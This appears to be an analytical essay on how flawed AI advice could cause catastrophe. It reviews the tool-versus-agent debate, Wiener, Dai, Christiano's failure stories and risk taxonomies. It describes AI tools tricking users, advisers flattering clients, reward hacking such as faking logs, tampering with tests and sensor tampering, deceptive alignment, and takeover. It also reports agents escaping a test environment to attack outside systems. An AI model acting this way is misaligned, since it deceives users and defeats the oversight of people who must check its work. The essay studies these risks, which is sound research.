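The first three steps don't require an AI with hidden aims. They would also apply to the cabinet that received an eighty-page epidemic plan. The fourth step involves an aim that the designers wrote themselves but chose badly. Training models on people's approval creates the same problem.

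Yudkowsky's examples make people seem more helpless than they are. People can often check a result without understanding how the AI reached it. They can see whether Deep Blue wins without following its reasoning, and a laboratory can make the protein and test it. They are in real trouble when they can neither follow the reasoning nor check the result beforehand, as with an epidemic plan that can't be fully tested until the epidemic happens.

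Armstrong (2012) makes a stronger case in *Tools versus agents*. He assumes a superintelligent tool with no objectives except those people give it. If someone asks it how to prevent human suffering, it might list killing everyone as well as curing every disease. Karnofsky's user would choose the cure, but Armstrong points out that a real plan would consist of instructions such as funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. The user can't tell from these instructions where the plan leads, and so depends on the AI's summary.

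It is also hard to train an AI to summarise such plans well. People can't pick the best of several summaries, because they don't know what the summaries describe. They could train the AI on small problems, but this wouldn't guarantee a good summary of a plan that affects the whole future. Armstrong thinks people could do some spot-checking at best. These difficulties apply to an AI that tries to summarise well but leaves out something important.

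Armstrong then returns to deception, arguing that a tool AI would be "driven to trick us". If a plan consisted of killing one named person after another, people would become suspicious after the first few deaths and stop, so the plan would achieve nothing. A tool looking for effective plans would therefore favour ones that people wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. A commenter replied that the tool might only be scoring what each plan would achieve if people carried it out. In that case, people's reluctance wouldn't affect a plan's score, and making the plan look attractive wouldn't raise it. Armstrong's conclusion therefore depends on how the tool scores plans. His point about summaries is more robust because it doesn't depend on this.

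Another commenter objected that Karnofsky had in mind a less powerful and more transparent system. People know how a simple spam filter works and how to adjust it, even if they can't interpret every number inside. Someone else answered that the natural way to make the filter more accurate is to switch to a method whose results are much harder to interpret. If that holds generally, people will understand the most useful systems least. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post similarly thought that most of the benefit of a very advanced AI would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them, but feared that in following them people might unknowingly help the AI take over the world.

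### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen gave a different reason not to rely on tool AI, which is that people won't keep it as a tool. His argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* has four steps:

1. A tool needs a person to approve and carry out each action, and people are slow and expensive.
2. An agent that acts for itself will therefore do many jobs better, so its owner will gain an advantage over competitors who use tools.
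3. Agents will also be better at learning and reasoning. An AI that can choose its actions can choose which data to study, how long to think and which other programs to consult.
4. Competition will therefore push people to turn their tools into agents, even if they would feel safer with tools.

A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post had described the same thing on a small scale. He wrote programs that answered questions, and once a program did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. He said it had taken him long experience and many errors to do this without causing a mess. Karnofsky himself expected people to drop some human reviews of a tool's requests for data "after it has become clear that these steps work as intended".

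Developers have largely moved toward agents, as Branwen predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. RAND has modelled the economic effects of a "Tool World" and an "Agent World", and describes the first as the result of restricting AI to assistive tools. On that description, AI would be limited to giving advice only if people insisted on it.

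If the person approving a plan can check it, the safety may be worth the delay. Otherwise, approval takes time and catches very few errors, so the owner has a good reason to stop requiring it. This suggests that harm through advice could be a temporary problem, common only until agents take over the decisions, which would be a decent reason to neglect the subject.

But the pressure to remove people is much stronger in some jobs than in others. A trading firm can lose money in the time it takes someone to read a recommendation. A cabinet has days to decide whether to close the schools, and the law generally requires ministers to make that decision. Some of the most consequential choices may therefore stay with people the longest. Agents also produce advice. One might run an entire research project unsupervised and still hand the result to a person who decides what to do with it.

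Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, adds that the advice itself could speed up a tool's change into an agent. The best plan makes the best use of the available resources, including the AI, so a tool might honestly recommend that people put it in charge. People who couldn't evaluate the plan might agree, but the danger would then come from the agent they had created.

### How much of the debate was about honest error?

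The worries in this debate differ in what they require of the AI, and writers gave them very different amounts of attention.

| Worry | What it requires | How far writers took it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI persuades people to give it power | Hidden aims | At length |
| A tool's search turns into an agent | An aim nobody intended | At length |
| The AI chooses explanations for their effect on the reader | A badly chosen aim | Several examples |
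| A forecast makes itself come true | No hidden aim, and not even an error | A formal argument and replies |
| People follow a plan they can't check | Only error | A few paragraphs by Yudkowsky and Armstrong |
| The AI doesn't know what its preview leaves out | Only error | One paragraph by Grace |
| People come to depend on the AI | Only dependence | Mostly in passing |

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to *Thinking inside the box*, his 2012 paper with Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, Armstrong accepts that an oracle could mislead people or that they could come to depend on it. But the literature on oracles was mostly about confining an AI that might be hostile. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work, notes that people sometimes treat the study of oracles as the study of "boxed" oracles, which their makers have shut off from the world. The *Oracle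 AI* wiki page lists more than 80 posts. Judging by their titles, which are a crude guide, many concern self-fulfilling predictions, cooperation between oracles or abstract mathematics, and hardly any seem to be about how people check an answer.

Honest error came up in the discussion of Muehlhauser's taxonomy. A reader asked for an example of a disaster caused by an AI with no goals. Someone suggested that it might misunderstand a request for a cake recipe and supply a recipe for self-replicating machines that consume everything. A more serious reply was that an answer might satisfy the question but violate an unstated assumption, such as a cure for cancer that kills every living cell. The first reader answered that safety tests would catch such a therapy, and that a goalless AI seemed no more likely than a well-meaning but imperfect human to design something that passed every test and still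 caused a disaster.

This is a good objection, and in 2025 Shah and colleagues gave much the same reason for leaving AI mistakes out of their safety plan. The objection is strongest for drugs, because regulators require trials before anyone can sell them. Governments don't run trials of an epidemic plan or an economic forecast before acting on it. The comparison with a human expert also leaves out the differences in trust and scale.

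Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Armstrong didn't estimate how often people would miss a flawed answer, and they didn't work through a case in which an honest mistake by the AI led to a catastrophe. One reason is that writers in the debate were usually imagining a superintelligence, which would make few ordinary mistakes, so its aims seemed the bigger problem. Mistakes matter more with an AI that is good enough for people to trust but still wrong fairly often. Another is that in 2012 there was no widely used general-purpose AI adviser to study.

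Yudkowsky saw that something was missing. He wrote that anyone choosing between a tool and an agent would have to understand "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He said he had thought about this a good deal but hadn't made much progress on stating it precisely.

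## Which earlier accounts placed the failure in human choices?

Long before the debate over oracles, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried that people would hand decisions to machines without asking how the machines made them. In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that people's own judgement could fail even if an AI served them faithfully. A year later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described a society that sets measurable targets for its AI systems and gradually loses control of its future.

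All three accounts centre on a human mistake, though rarely one as simple as believing a wrong answer. Wiener was mainly concerned with the purpose people give a machine, Dai with the values they use to judge its proposals, and Christiano with the measures of success they choose. Christiano's account comes closest to harm through advice, but his recent warnings are about takeover.

### Wiener's governing machine

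Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised) discusses a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that the Dominican friar Père Dubarle had imagined in a newspaper review in December 1948. The machine would collect figures on production and markets, work out how people would probably react, and find the best decision for the state. Dubarle doubted that anyone could build one soon, because people change their behaviour in response to events and so the rules of politics keep changing. He cited the Gallup Poll's failure in that year's American election.

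Wiener thought this machine was far too crude to seize control by itself. He worried that a ruling group would use it to tighten its hold on everyone else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them. The first would be misuse. But Wiener also thought planners on both sides of the Cold War were already treating world politics as a mathematical game, and many of them presumably believed the method was sound.

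He contrasted know-how with "know-what", the ability to decide which purposes are worth having. People with plenty of know-how and little know-what, he wrote, would accept a machine's decisions "without too much inquiry as to the motives and principles behind these". He compared them to the father in the story *The Monkey's Paw*, who wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that can't learn will follow instructions as literally as the paw did, while one that can learn may make decisions that people would never have accepted. Whoever lets either kind of machine choose is still responsible for the choice.

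Wiener extended the warning to government bureaus, armies and corporations, which he regarded as machines made of people. He thought that people who ask them the wrong questions will not get the right answers. On this view, harm through AI advice is a new version of a fairly old problem.

Ten years later, Wiener (1960) explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* why people might not catch a machine's mistake in time. Programs that learned to play draughts could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and the programmers no longer understood many of the steps behind the moves. If a machine finishes its task before anyone understands its method, criticism comes too late. For example, the owner of an automated bottle factory set to maximize output might go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsold bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production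 six months earlier.

Being able to switch the machine off doesn't solve this problem, because people may lack the information to know that they should. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but he can't stand up because he gets no sense of his position from them. The cabinet with the flawed epidemic plan lacked the information it needed until the case counts came in.

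Wiener's most alarming example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It can't learn from real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener's machine launches the weapons itself. If it only recommended a plan to a general, this would be a case of harm through advice. The general could prevent the harm only if he realised that the scoring was wrong, and he might well not if he had trained on the same war games.

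The article also mentions how advice could lead to something more like a takeover. Wiener supposed that in ancient Rome a clever Greek slave must often have steered his less intelligent master instead of obeying him. He thought machines might come to do the same as they improved.

### Dai's doubts about human judgement

Wiener's remedy was to make sure that the machine's purpose is the one people really want. Dai argued in 2018 that people may be unable to do this in circumstances unlike any they have known.

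Dai started from two known weaknesses of machine learning. A model often fails on inputs that differ from its training data (distributional shift), and it can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors, such as a photograph with tiny changes that make an image classifier mislabel it. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Our moral instincts developed in response to a narrow range of situations, and outside that range they may produce more or less random judgments.

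He gave the example of someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it acceptable to shut the game down? Does it help to save the game first, if nobody plans to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Few people have reliable instincts about this. Leaving the game running isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

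Suppose the player has an AI that is aligned in the sense that it tries to do what she wants. It has to learn from her what to do about the creatures, but the way it explains the choice may push her towards a view she would not otherwise have reached. A very cautious AI may do nothing or settle for poor options that seem safe, while one that isn't cautious enough may corrupt her values despite trying hard not to. Dai expected the problem to get worse if AI speeds up technology more than moral thinking, because people would face more of these choices with less time to consider them.

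Other people could also exploit the same weakness on purpose. Dai pointed out that this would favour dogmatic people, because someone certain of a mistaken ideology can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind. People who think they still have something to learn can't do that, so they remain open to bad arguments as well as good ones.

Several researchers doubted the analogy. One replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth, and that such reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai agreed that careful reasoning might eventually get people to the right answer, but thought it could go wrong for a long time first, especially if someone is searching for arguments that are persuasive but false. Another commenter thought the danger lay in reasoning and that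 instinct was the safeguard, because people's gut feelings object when a grand theory implies that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age. Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning can each check the other, although both can be wrong in the same direction.

Dai's historical examples are better evidence than the analogy, which alone doesn't show how fragile human values are. He mentioned Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as cases where people exploited other people's weaknesses without any help from AI. These cases show that large numbers of people can adopt terrible beliefs, though many others at the time did not.

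Only part of Dai's worry is about flawed advice. If the AI gives the player a bad argument that she finds convincing, and she acts on it in good faith, that is harm through advice. But if the AI describes the creatures accurately and she still makes a terrible choice, the fault is in her judgement. In a later exchange with Christiano, Dai described harm through advice on a much larger scale, in which people fall under the influence of AI advisers that are extremely convincing but can't reason well about philosophy.

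### Christiano's slow failure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, wanted to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise and quickly overpowers humanity. He told the story in two parts and said that none of the concerns in it were new. Part I begins with a contrast that he credits to Dai, between persuading someone and helping them work out what is true. The argument then runs as follows:

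1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work.
2. It works badly for goals that are hard to measure. If Bob wants to know whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, someone has to understand the question.
3. Machine learning widens the gap, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for reaching a measurable goal.
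4. People try to use this power by choosing proxies for what they care about. Companies pursue profit, police forces try to reduce complaints, and legislators try to look as if they are solving problems.
5. The proxies eventually come apart from the real goals. For example, a police force can reduce complaints by suppressing them or by hiding its failures.
6. For a while, people notice and choose better proxies. As the system becomes more complex, they need AI to do this too, and that AI is also pursuing something easy to measure. In the end, the combined effect of all these systems is to resist large-scale repairs.

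In one of Christiano's examples, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Eventually they have no real effect, because the advisers around them manipulate them into thinking that they do.

Suppose one of these investors pays to clean up a polluted river, and her AI adviser is trained on how satisfied clients are with its reports. Reports of progress score well, so training favours whatever produces them, including taking water samples where the river is cleanest. The investor reads that the fish are returning and funds the same failing method for another ten years. This kind of harm through advice requires only a measure of success that the adviser can meet by satisfying her.

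A society in this position could find it very hard to know that it was in trouble. People would get richer for a while, and some of the early damage would look like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano expected educated people to disagree in good faith about whether things were going well. Others would sense that something was wrong, but their demands for reform would mostly fail to address the real problem. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" because there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

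Part II describes a different kind of AI, one that seeks influence for itself. Developers may come across such systems while searching for ones that perform well in training, because doing what developers reward is a good way to gain influence. Like Bostrom's AI that cooperates only while cooperation benefits it, these systems behave well until people could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Then a shock such as a war or a cyberattack sets off a rapid series of failures, which Christiano called "going out with a bang".

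Advice plays a different role in each part. The river adviser gives misleading reports because they score well. The influence-seekers in Part II make policy recommendations that seem reasonable so that more people will consult them. People could act on good advice from them for years, and the harm would come from the trust that advice had earned.

Christiano expected the two to interact, and said there is no clean separation between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that isn't pursuing the proxy at all.

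### How people read it

Dai replied that no single story could capture most of the risk. His other examples included AI-powered propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane, and groups of people who each use AI to help build their own terrible utopia. Christiano answered that he was describing only what would happen if people failed to make AI systems try to do what they want. Dai had missed this limit, partly because a formatting bug had garbled the post, but he still worried that readers would remember a vivid story and come to see it as the main danger, or the only one.

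The news site Vox then published a summary in which Part I ended with humans becoming irrelevant. Even after a collapse, people would still listen to advice from the machines that had caused it. A commenter on *What failure looks like* objected that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies were involved. The commenter thought AI systems with the wrong goals would end up controlling military force and use it against people who tried to take back control.

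Christiano largely agreed. He said Part I was misleading in one sense, because it focused on the last period when people could still do something, and a robot takeover would follow fairly soon, perhaps within about a year. He chose that focus because he thought many people saw the problem as stopping an AI from killing everyone, which he considered the easier part. He thought developers could probably train a system to avoid plans whose predicted results look bad on video, but things could go badly wrong while the videos still looked fine, because the trouble lay in facts too complicated for people to grasp.

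This reply makes Part I much less of an alternative to takeover than it first appears. The misled investors and voters are victims in the story, but they matter mainly because they fail to stop what comes next.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, tried to make Part I more precise. AI systems don't directly cause extinction in Part I, so Clarke asked why people would be unable to reverse the situation, and proposed five reasons. Competition pushes people towards short-term results, those who profit will lobby against regulation, and it may be unclear for a long time whether anything is wrong. Later, society may depend too heavily on the systems to remove them, and the systems may resist removal.

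The first three reasons are largely about people. Clarke imagines a police chief who realises that a cheap predictive algorithm is producing unfair results. Dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime rate and damage the chief's career, so the chief keeps it. Rohin Shah questioned this example because it isn't obvious that people would prefer more crime, higher costs and only human bias to keeping the algorithm. He thought dependence and resistance were more important reasons. He liked Clarke's comparison with the colonisation of New Zealand, where each Māori chief needed guns and trade with the British brought benefits at first.

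The police chief knows the algorithm is flawed and keeps it anyway, so her problem is not quite one of bad advice. She would need different incentives, whereas better checking would help the river investor, who does not know the advice is flawed.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, criticised Part I at greater length. He argued that people usually benefit from new technologies and tend to stop clearly harmful uses. He also doubted that most institutions face such intense pressure to perform, and said he would be delighted if voters started examining laws at all. Ngo later wrote that he no longer fully endorsed his criticism, because readers' comments had persuaded him that he had misread Christiano as describing competition to use narrow AI systems, each trained on a simple measure.

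One of Ngo's points still holds after the correction. To hide police failures from every survey and study, an AI has to plan ahead and outwit the people investigating. Ngo thought that such an AI should be able to learn vague, worthwhile goals as well as simple measures. If it learned the wrong goals anyway and resisted correction, it would be the misaligned agent that the takeover arguments describe. This is a strong reason to doubt that the last stages of Part I are a separate route. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the early stages are, because a river adviser can pick flattering samples without outwitting anyone.

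### From flattery to takeover

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world where AI systems run factories, trade, write most code and give strategic advice, and where few people understand the most important fields. People can't judge an AI's reasoning, so they do what it recommends, see how they like the result, and train it accordingly. This encourages reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

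He ordered examples of reward hacking by severity. In the mildest, a system flatters or deceives the people who rate it. In more serious ones, it writes code that interferes with the tests, fakes the logs that would reveal an error, or breaks into a server to hide what happened. In the most extreme, AI systems together disempower humanity, leaving nobody able to lower their scores afterward.

An audience member asked why a system would keep moving towards more dangerous behaviour. Christiano said it might not, because people would catch and penalise many of the intermediate tricks, making them mistakes for the system. It might then learn to behave well, or to misbehave only when nobody could punish it, and he didn't know which was more likely. He discussed deceptive alignment as a second danger, in which a system with some unrelated goal behaves well in training so that developers won't change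 it. He called the two dangers "connected" and thought that together they made takeover more plausible than either would alone.

By November 2026, AI takeover had become Christiano's main message. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the published text of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano (2026) says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that anyone who tried to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He would put the chance at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high.

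He also said that any such figure is a subjective opinion, and his own have varied. In 2019 he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He is concerned partly about the speed of progress. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told the audience AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October than had been made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning.

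The path he now describes starts with current training, which, according to the summary published with the lectures, produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) gives the next step, in which a system starts to treat the rules, and the people who impose them, as obstacles.

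In his main example, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they escaped the test environment, reached the internet and attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fakti.bg reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Christiano thinks this was close to how a takeover attempt would unfold, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to take over completely. Those exceptions are large, so although the incident shows that agents will cooperate on a serious attack without being told to, it is much weaker evidence that they would try to take control.

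The two routes of 2019 have therefore largely merged in Christiano's account. As in Part I, the trouble starts with systems that pursue what people can measure. The ending is closer to Part II, with AI systems that people can't remove. Christiano now puts less emphasis on the outcome in which people stay formally in charge, are misled about how things are going, and never come to agree that something is wrong.

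That outcome is worth keeping separate because Christiano's argument for escalation depends on people catching the milder tricks. Being caught could teach a system to hide its tricks better or to wait for a chance to take over. The river investor never catches her adviser. It already receives excellent scores for telling her what she hopes to hear, so training puts little pressure on it to try anything more ambitious. The river stays polluted because of what she does with the reports.

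Christiano still worries about people relying on work they can't check. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that a month before the lectures, he predicted that people would soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow. They would then have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems.

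## How do broader classifications of AI risk treat advice?

Most broad classifications of AI risk can accommodate flawed advice, but hardly any give it its own category. They usually divide it among several, such as false information, overreliance and misalignment. Classifications that focus on catastrophe are more likely to leave it out.

This section helps test the charge that the field has neglected harm through flawed AI advice. It checks whether each document has a category for a well-meaning person misled by an AI, whether it treats the result as a possible existential catastrophe, and whether it attaches any research to the problem. The documents are well-known classifications from 2016 to 2023 and newer ones from companies, academics and an international panel. They are not a random sample, so they can show how advice tends to be classified, but not what share of the field overlooks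 it.

### Older classifications

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises how about twenty earlier works classify the dangers of AI. Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy sorts dangers by whether they arise before or after deployment and whether their cause is internal or external. This helps people work out how a system became dangerous, but it doesn't distinguish an AI that acts on its own mistake from one that passes the mistake on to a person.

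In a 2018 classification, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger sort global catastrophes by how advanced the AI is and whose agency is involved. That agency may belong to a human, an AI, many agents or nobody, or it may lie in the relationship between an AI and a human. The last category would cover the ministries that released the soil bacterium on an AI's advice, but it would presumably also cover an AI that blackmails its operator, which is a very different problem.

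In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside divided catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The ministries weren't malicious or in an AI race, and their AI wasn't rogue. Their case fits under organisational risks only if their own procedures were at fault.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, also in 2023, sorted risks by who is accountable for them. Chin lists their six types as diffusion of responsibility, "bigger than expected", "worse than expected", wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. The bacterium fits "worse than expected", but so does any product that turns out to do harm, and most such products don't cause harm by persuading anyone of something false.

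Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) comes closer to addressing harm through advice. In one of its scenarios, an AI stays confined but ends up effectively in control because people get used to following its recommendations. The AI gains control through advice, but the outcome is still a takeover.

An annex to a UK government discussion paper on frontier AI is the clearest counterexample to the charge of neglect. According to Chin, it describes three broad pathways to catastrophe: misalignment, a single point of failure and overreliance. So at least one government has put excessive trust in AI on the same level as misalignment. But overreliance covers more than advice. For example, a country can depend too heavily on an AI that runs its electricity grid, even if nobody asks the AI for advice.

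### DeepMind's 2022 review

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind reviewed ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They wrote their *Threat Model Literature Review* to help choose between alignment research projects, so it is a good guide to the dangers shaping research at the time. Because it covers only misaligned AI, it excludes an AI's sincere mistakes.

The reviewers sorted the accounts by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path from there to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the feedback it receives, as the river adviser did by taking samples where the water was cleanest. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. The path is either misaligned power-seeking or the interaction of many systems.

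| Technical cause | Path to catastrophe | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Power-seeking | Carlsmith; Christiano's Part II; Ajeya Cotra; Richard Ngo; Rohin Shah |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Power-seeking | Nate Soares; Evan Hubinger |
| Specification gaming | Power-seeking | Michael Cohen and colleagues |
| Specification gaming | Interaction of many systems | Critch; Christiano's Part I |

Eight of the ten accounts end in power-seeking. Flawed advice appears in some of them as an early symptom. In Ngo's account, a model trained to produce compelling results might falsify experimental data, and one trained on human approval might play down evidence of its mistakes. Ngo expects people to detect such habits and train them away as long as their oversight is good enough. The problem begins when the model understands its training well enough to hide these habits. Its goals then generalise towards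 gaining power. The review's summary doesn't discuss what might happen if someone acted on the falsified data.

Cotra imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, then deploys many copies to automate scientific research. Alex behaves well while people are in control, because that is how it earns reward, and seeks power once their control weakens. People in this scenario would rely on an enormous amount of AI research, but Cotra asks whether Alex is loyal, not whether its results are correct.

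Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward for keeping a room at a certain temperature. It can observe only the number on a sensor, not the reward itself, so it may learn that tampering with the sensor works as well as heating the room. On a small scale, this would mislead whoever reads the sensor. Their argument is about a far more capable agent that does whatever it takes to control its reward.

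Shah, Soares and Hubinger say less about what people believe. Shah argues that a large search for programs that perform well will tend to find ones that choose actions by their consequences. He argues that such a program will gather resources if its aim is wrong and more resources always help it achieve that aim. Soares expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than the methods that keep it aligned. Hubinger thinks training may favour models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

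One objection to Soares's argument is more relevant to advice than the argument itself. The reviewers credit Ngo with suggesting that the structure behind strong abilities might support accurate thinking before it supports pursuing goals. People might then have a superhuman tool before a superhuman agent, and in that period AI would affect the world largely through what it told people. The reviewers mention this possibility as a weakness in Soares's case and don't explore what could go wrong in that period.

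Their summary of Christiano's Part II excludes honest error. It defines failure as a system "intentionally" doing something people don't want, as opposed to not knowing what to do in unfamiliar conditions.

### The production web

Critch's account is one of the two that don't depend on power-seeking. He calls it the production web, and it unfolds roughly as follows:

1. A breakthrough allows companies to automate one kind of job, such as management. Companies that hold back lose out to those that don't.
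2. The automated companies trade heavily with one another, and new manufacturers appear that can build almost anything from the right raw materials.
3. Other companies automate further kinds of work, such as engineering. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all human workers.
4. Goods are plentiful and extremely cheap, but people can't understand how the companies produce them. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.
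5. People realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies are well defended.
6. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

Critch describes this as a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome hardly depends on which companies take part or which jobs disappear first, because competition to produce more pushes events in the same direction regardless. He therefore recommends looking for ways to change such pressures instead of trying to fix one AI system at a time.

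The board members in step 4 resemble the investor who believed her river was recovering. But with better information, the investor could stop paying for a method that doesn't work. In the production web, people learn the truth in step 5, too late for it to help them. Their earlier ignorance gives dependence and competition time to make the process irreversible. The reviewers also report that commenters doubted whether this would still be an existential risk if each AI system reliably did what its own user wanted.

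### Christiano's first story without power-seeking

The other exception is Part I of Christiano's story, in which society pursues what it can measure and gradually loses control of its future. The reviewers noticed that his original post was ambiguous about whether the AI systems in Part I seek power, and that his later comments suggested they do. They analysed a version in which the systems don't seek power, because it differed most from the other accounts and because many readers had understood the story that way.

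They found several points in the story's favour. Developers already train many systems on results that are easy to measure. The story requires only gradual progress, and AI progress had mostly been gradual. The same kind of failure already occurs elsewhere, for example in scientific malpractice and in social media that provokes outrage to attract attention.

The reviewers mainly doubted that the damage would last. They found it "less believable" that people would be unable to solve the problem if there were no adversary. If AI improves gradually, people may be able to keep replacing bad proxies with acceptable ones. The reviewers also suggested that the resulting society might not be much worse than a familiar one with corrupt officials and self-interested shareholders, and that AI might improve human reasoning enough to solve the problem without any special effort.

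The doubt about lasting damage is reasonable, and it resembles Carlsmith's reason for concentrating on power-seeking. But the reviewers give it only a couple of sentences, and they are judging a slow process that people have many chances to correct. People have only one chance to get an irreversible decision right, such as whether to release the bacterium. The suggestion that AI will improve human reasoning is weaker, because it assumes that the AI's advice is good. If the investor asked a second AI to check the first, and both had learned to please their clients, she would only become more confident in a method that doesn't work.

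### Classifications since 2025

The safety plan that Shah and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in 2025 lists four risk areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Although mistakes are one of the four, the plan's research programme covers wrong advice only if the AI knows that the advice is wrong.

The safety frameworks of the leading companies are narrower. Chin cites 2025 documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and notes that they generally require tests of particular capabilities. That year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, listed the areas of agreement as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

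Such frameworks omit advice partly because of how they work. A company tests whether a model has become able to do something dangerous and adds safeguards if it has. Wrong advice is a failure to do something useful, so a test of dangerous abilities won't detect it, and a mistake may even make the model look safer. Companies do have a commercial reason to reduce errors, because customers complain about wrong answers, but customers can complain only about errors they notice. The cabinet with the epidemic plan would have had no reason to complain until the case counts came in.

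Chin's own classification shows how this gap can spread to academic work. He examines six catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict. He chose the first three because companies already test for them. He added the others because they have different characteristics and more people now consider them credible. Gradual loss of control, which draws on Kasirzadeh's idea of disruptions that build up, comes closest to covering harm from advice. In Chin's example, however, people lose their autonomy because AI takes their jobs, not because it tells them anything untrue.

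Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether the AI succeeded at something dangerous or failed at something useful, and whether the source was a human, an AI or a combination. In the case of the epidemic plan, the harm was unintentional, the AI failed at something useful, and the source was a combination of an AI and a cabinet. Chin doesn't specifically mark any of his six risks as an AI failure or as a combination of human and AI. He marks some as variable, which leaves room for such cases but doesn't describe one.

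The countermeasures Chin lists are also uneven. He gives six for intentional harm, including checks on customers and stronger security, but one for failures of competence (creating trustworthy AI) and one for humans and AI in combination (developing frameworks for working together). These are examples, not a count of research projects, but they suggest that countermeasures against misuse are more developed. Chin says his six risks are not exhaustive and recommends exploring the dimensions to find others. Anyone who did so would probably identify advice as a risk fairly quickly. In a paragraph on related risks, he already mentions an argument that AI could have catastrophic effects by changing what people believe, simply because nobody told it not to.

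The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers nearly all the elements of harm through advice, from fabricated information to automation bias, but it treats them as separate topics. A reader could connect them to see how flawed advice leads to harm.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come closest to stating this route directly. They write that AI can contribute to catastrophe through connected systems, or indirectly, "through people and institutions acting on AI-generated information". They add that read-only access to a database prevents an AI from changing the data but doesn't prevent its outputs from influencing people.

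Despite this start, the paper doesn't give advice its own category. It goes on to discuss infrastructure, cyberattacks, military escalation, biological and chemical misuse, economic disruption, unreliable information, concentrated power and combinations of these. The section on unreliable information deals mainly with synthetic content, manipulation and public trust, none of which quite covers a confidential plan that misleads a cabinet.

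Sienicki and Sienicki then sort risks by where the agency lies. In AI-driven risk, an autonomous system causes much of the harm. In AI-enabled risk, AI makes a harmful user more capable. Sociotechnical risk comes from the way people, institutions and technology interact. It includes cases where an organisation causes disaster even though none of its members is malicious and no AI is misaligned. The cabinet belongs in this group, as do companies that skip safety tests under competitive pressure.

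Broader classifications of AI risk also set a demanding standard for calling harm from advice existential. They require an explanation of how a failure starts and spreads, why nobody stops it, and why humanity can't recover. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the others. The epidemic plan is a disaster, but the argument for calling it existential is incomplete by this standard, as are the arguments for many takeover scenarios.

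### The documents compared

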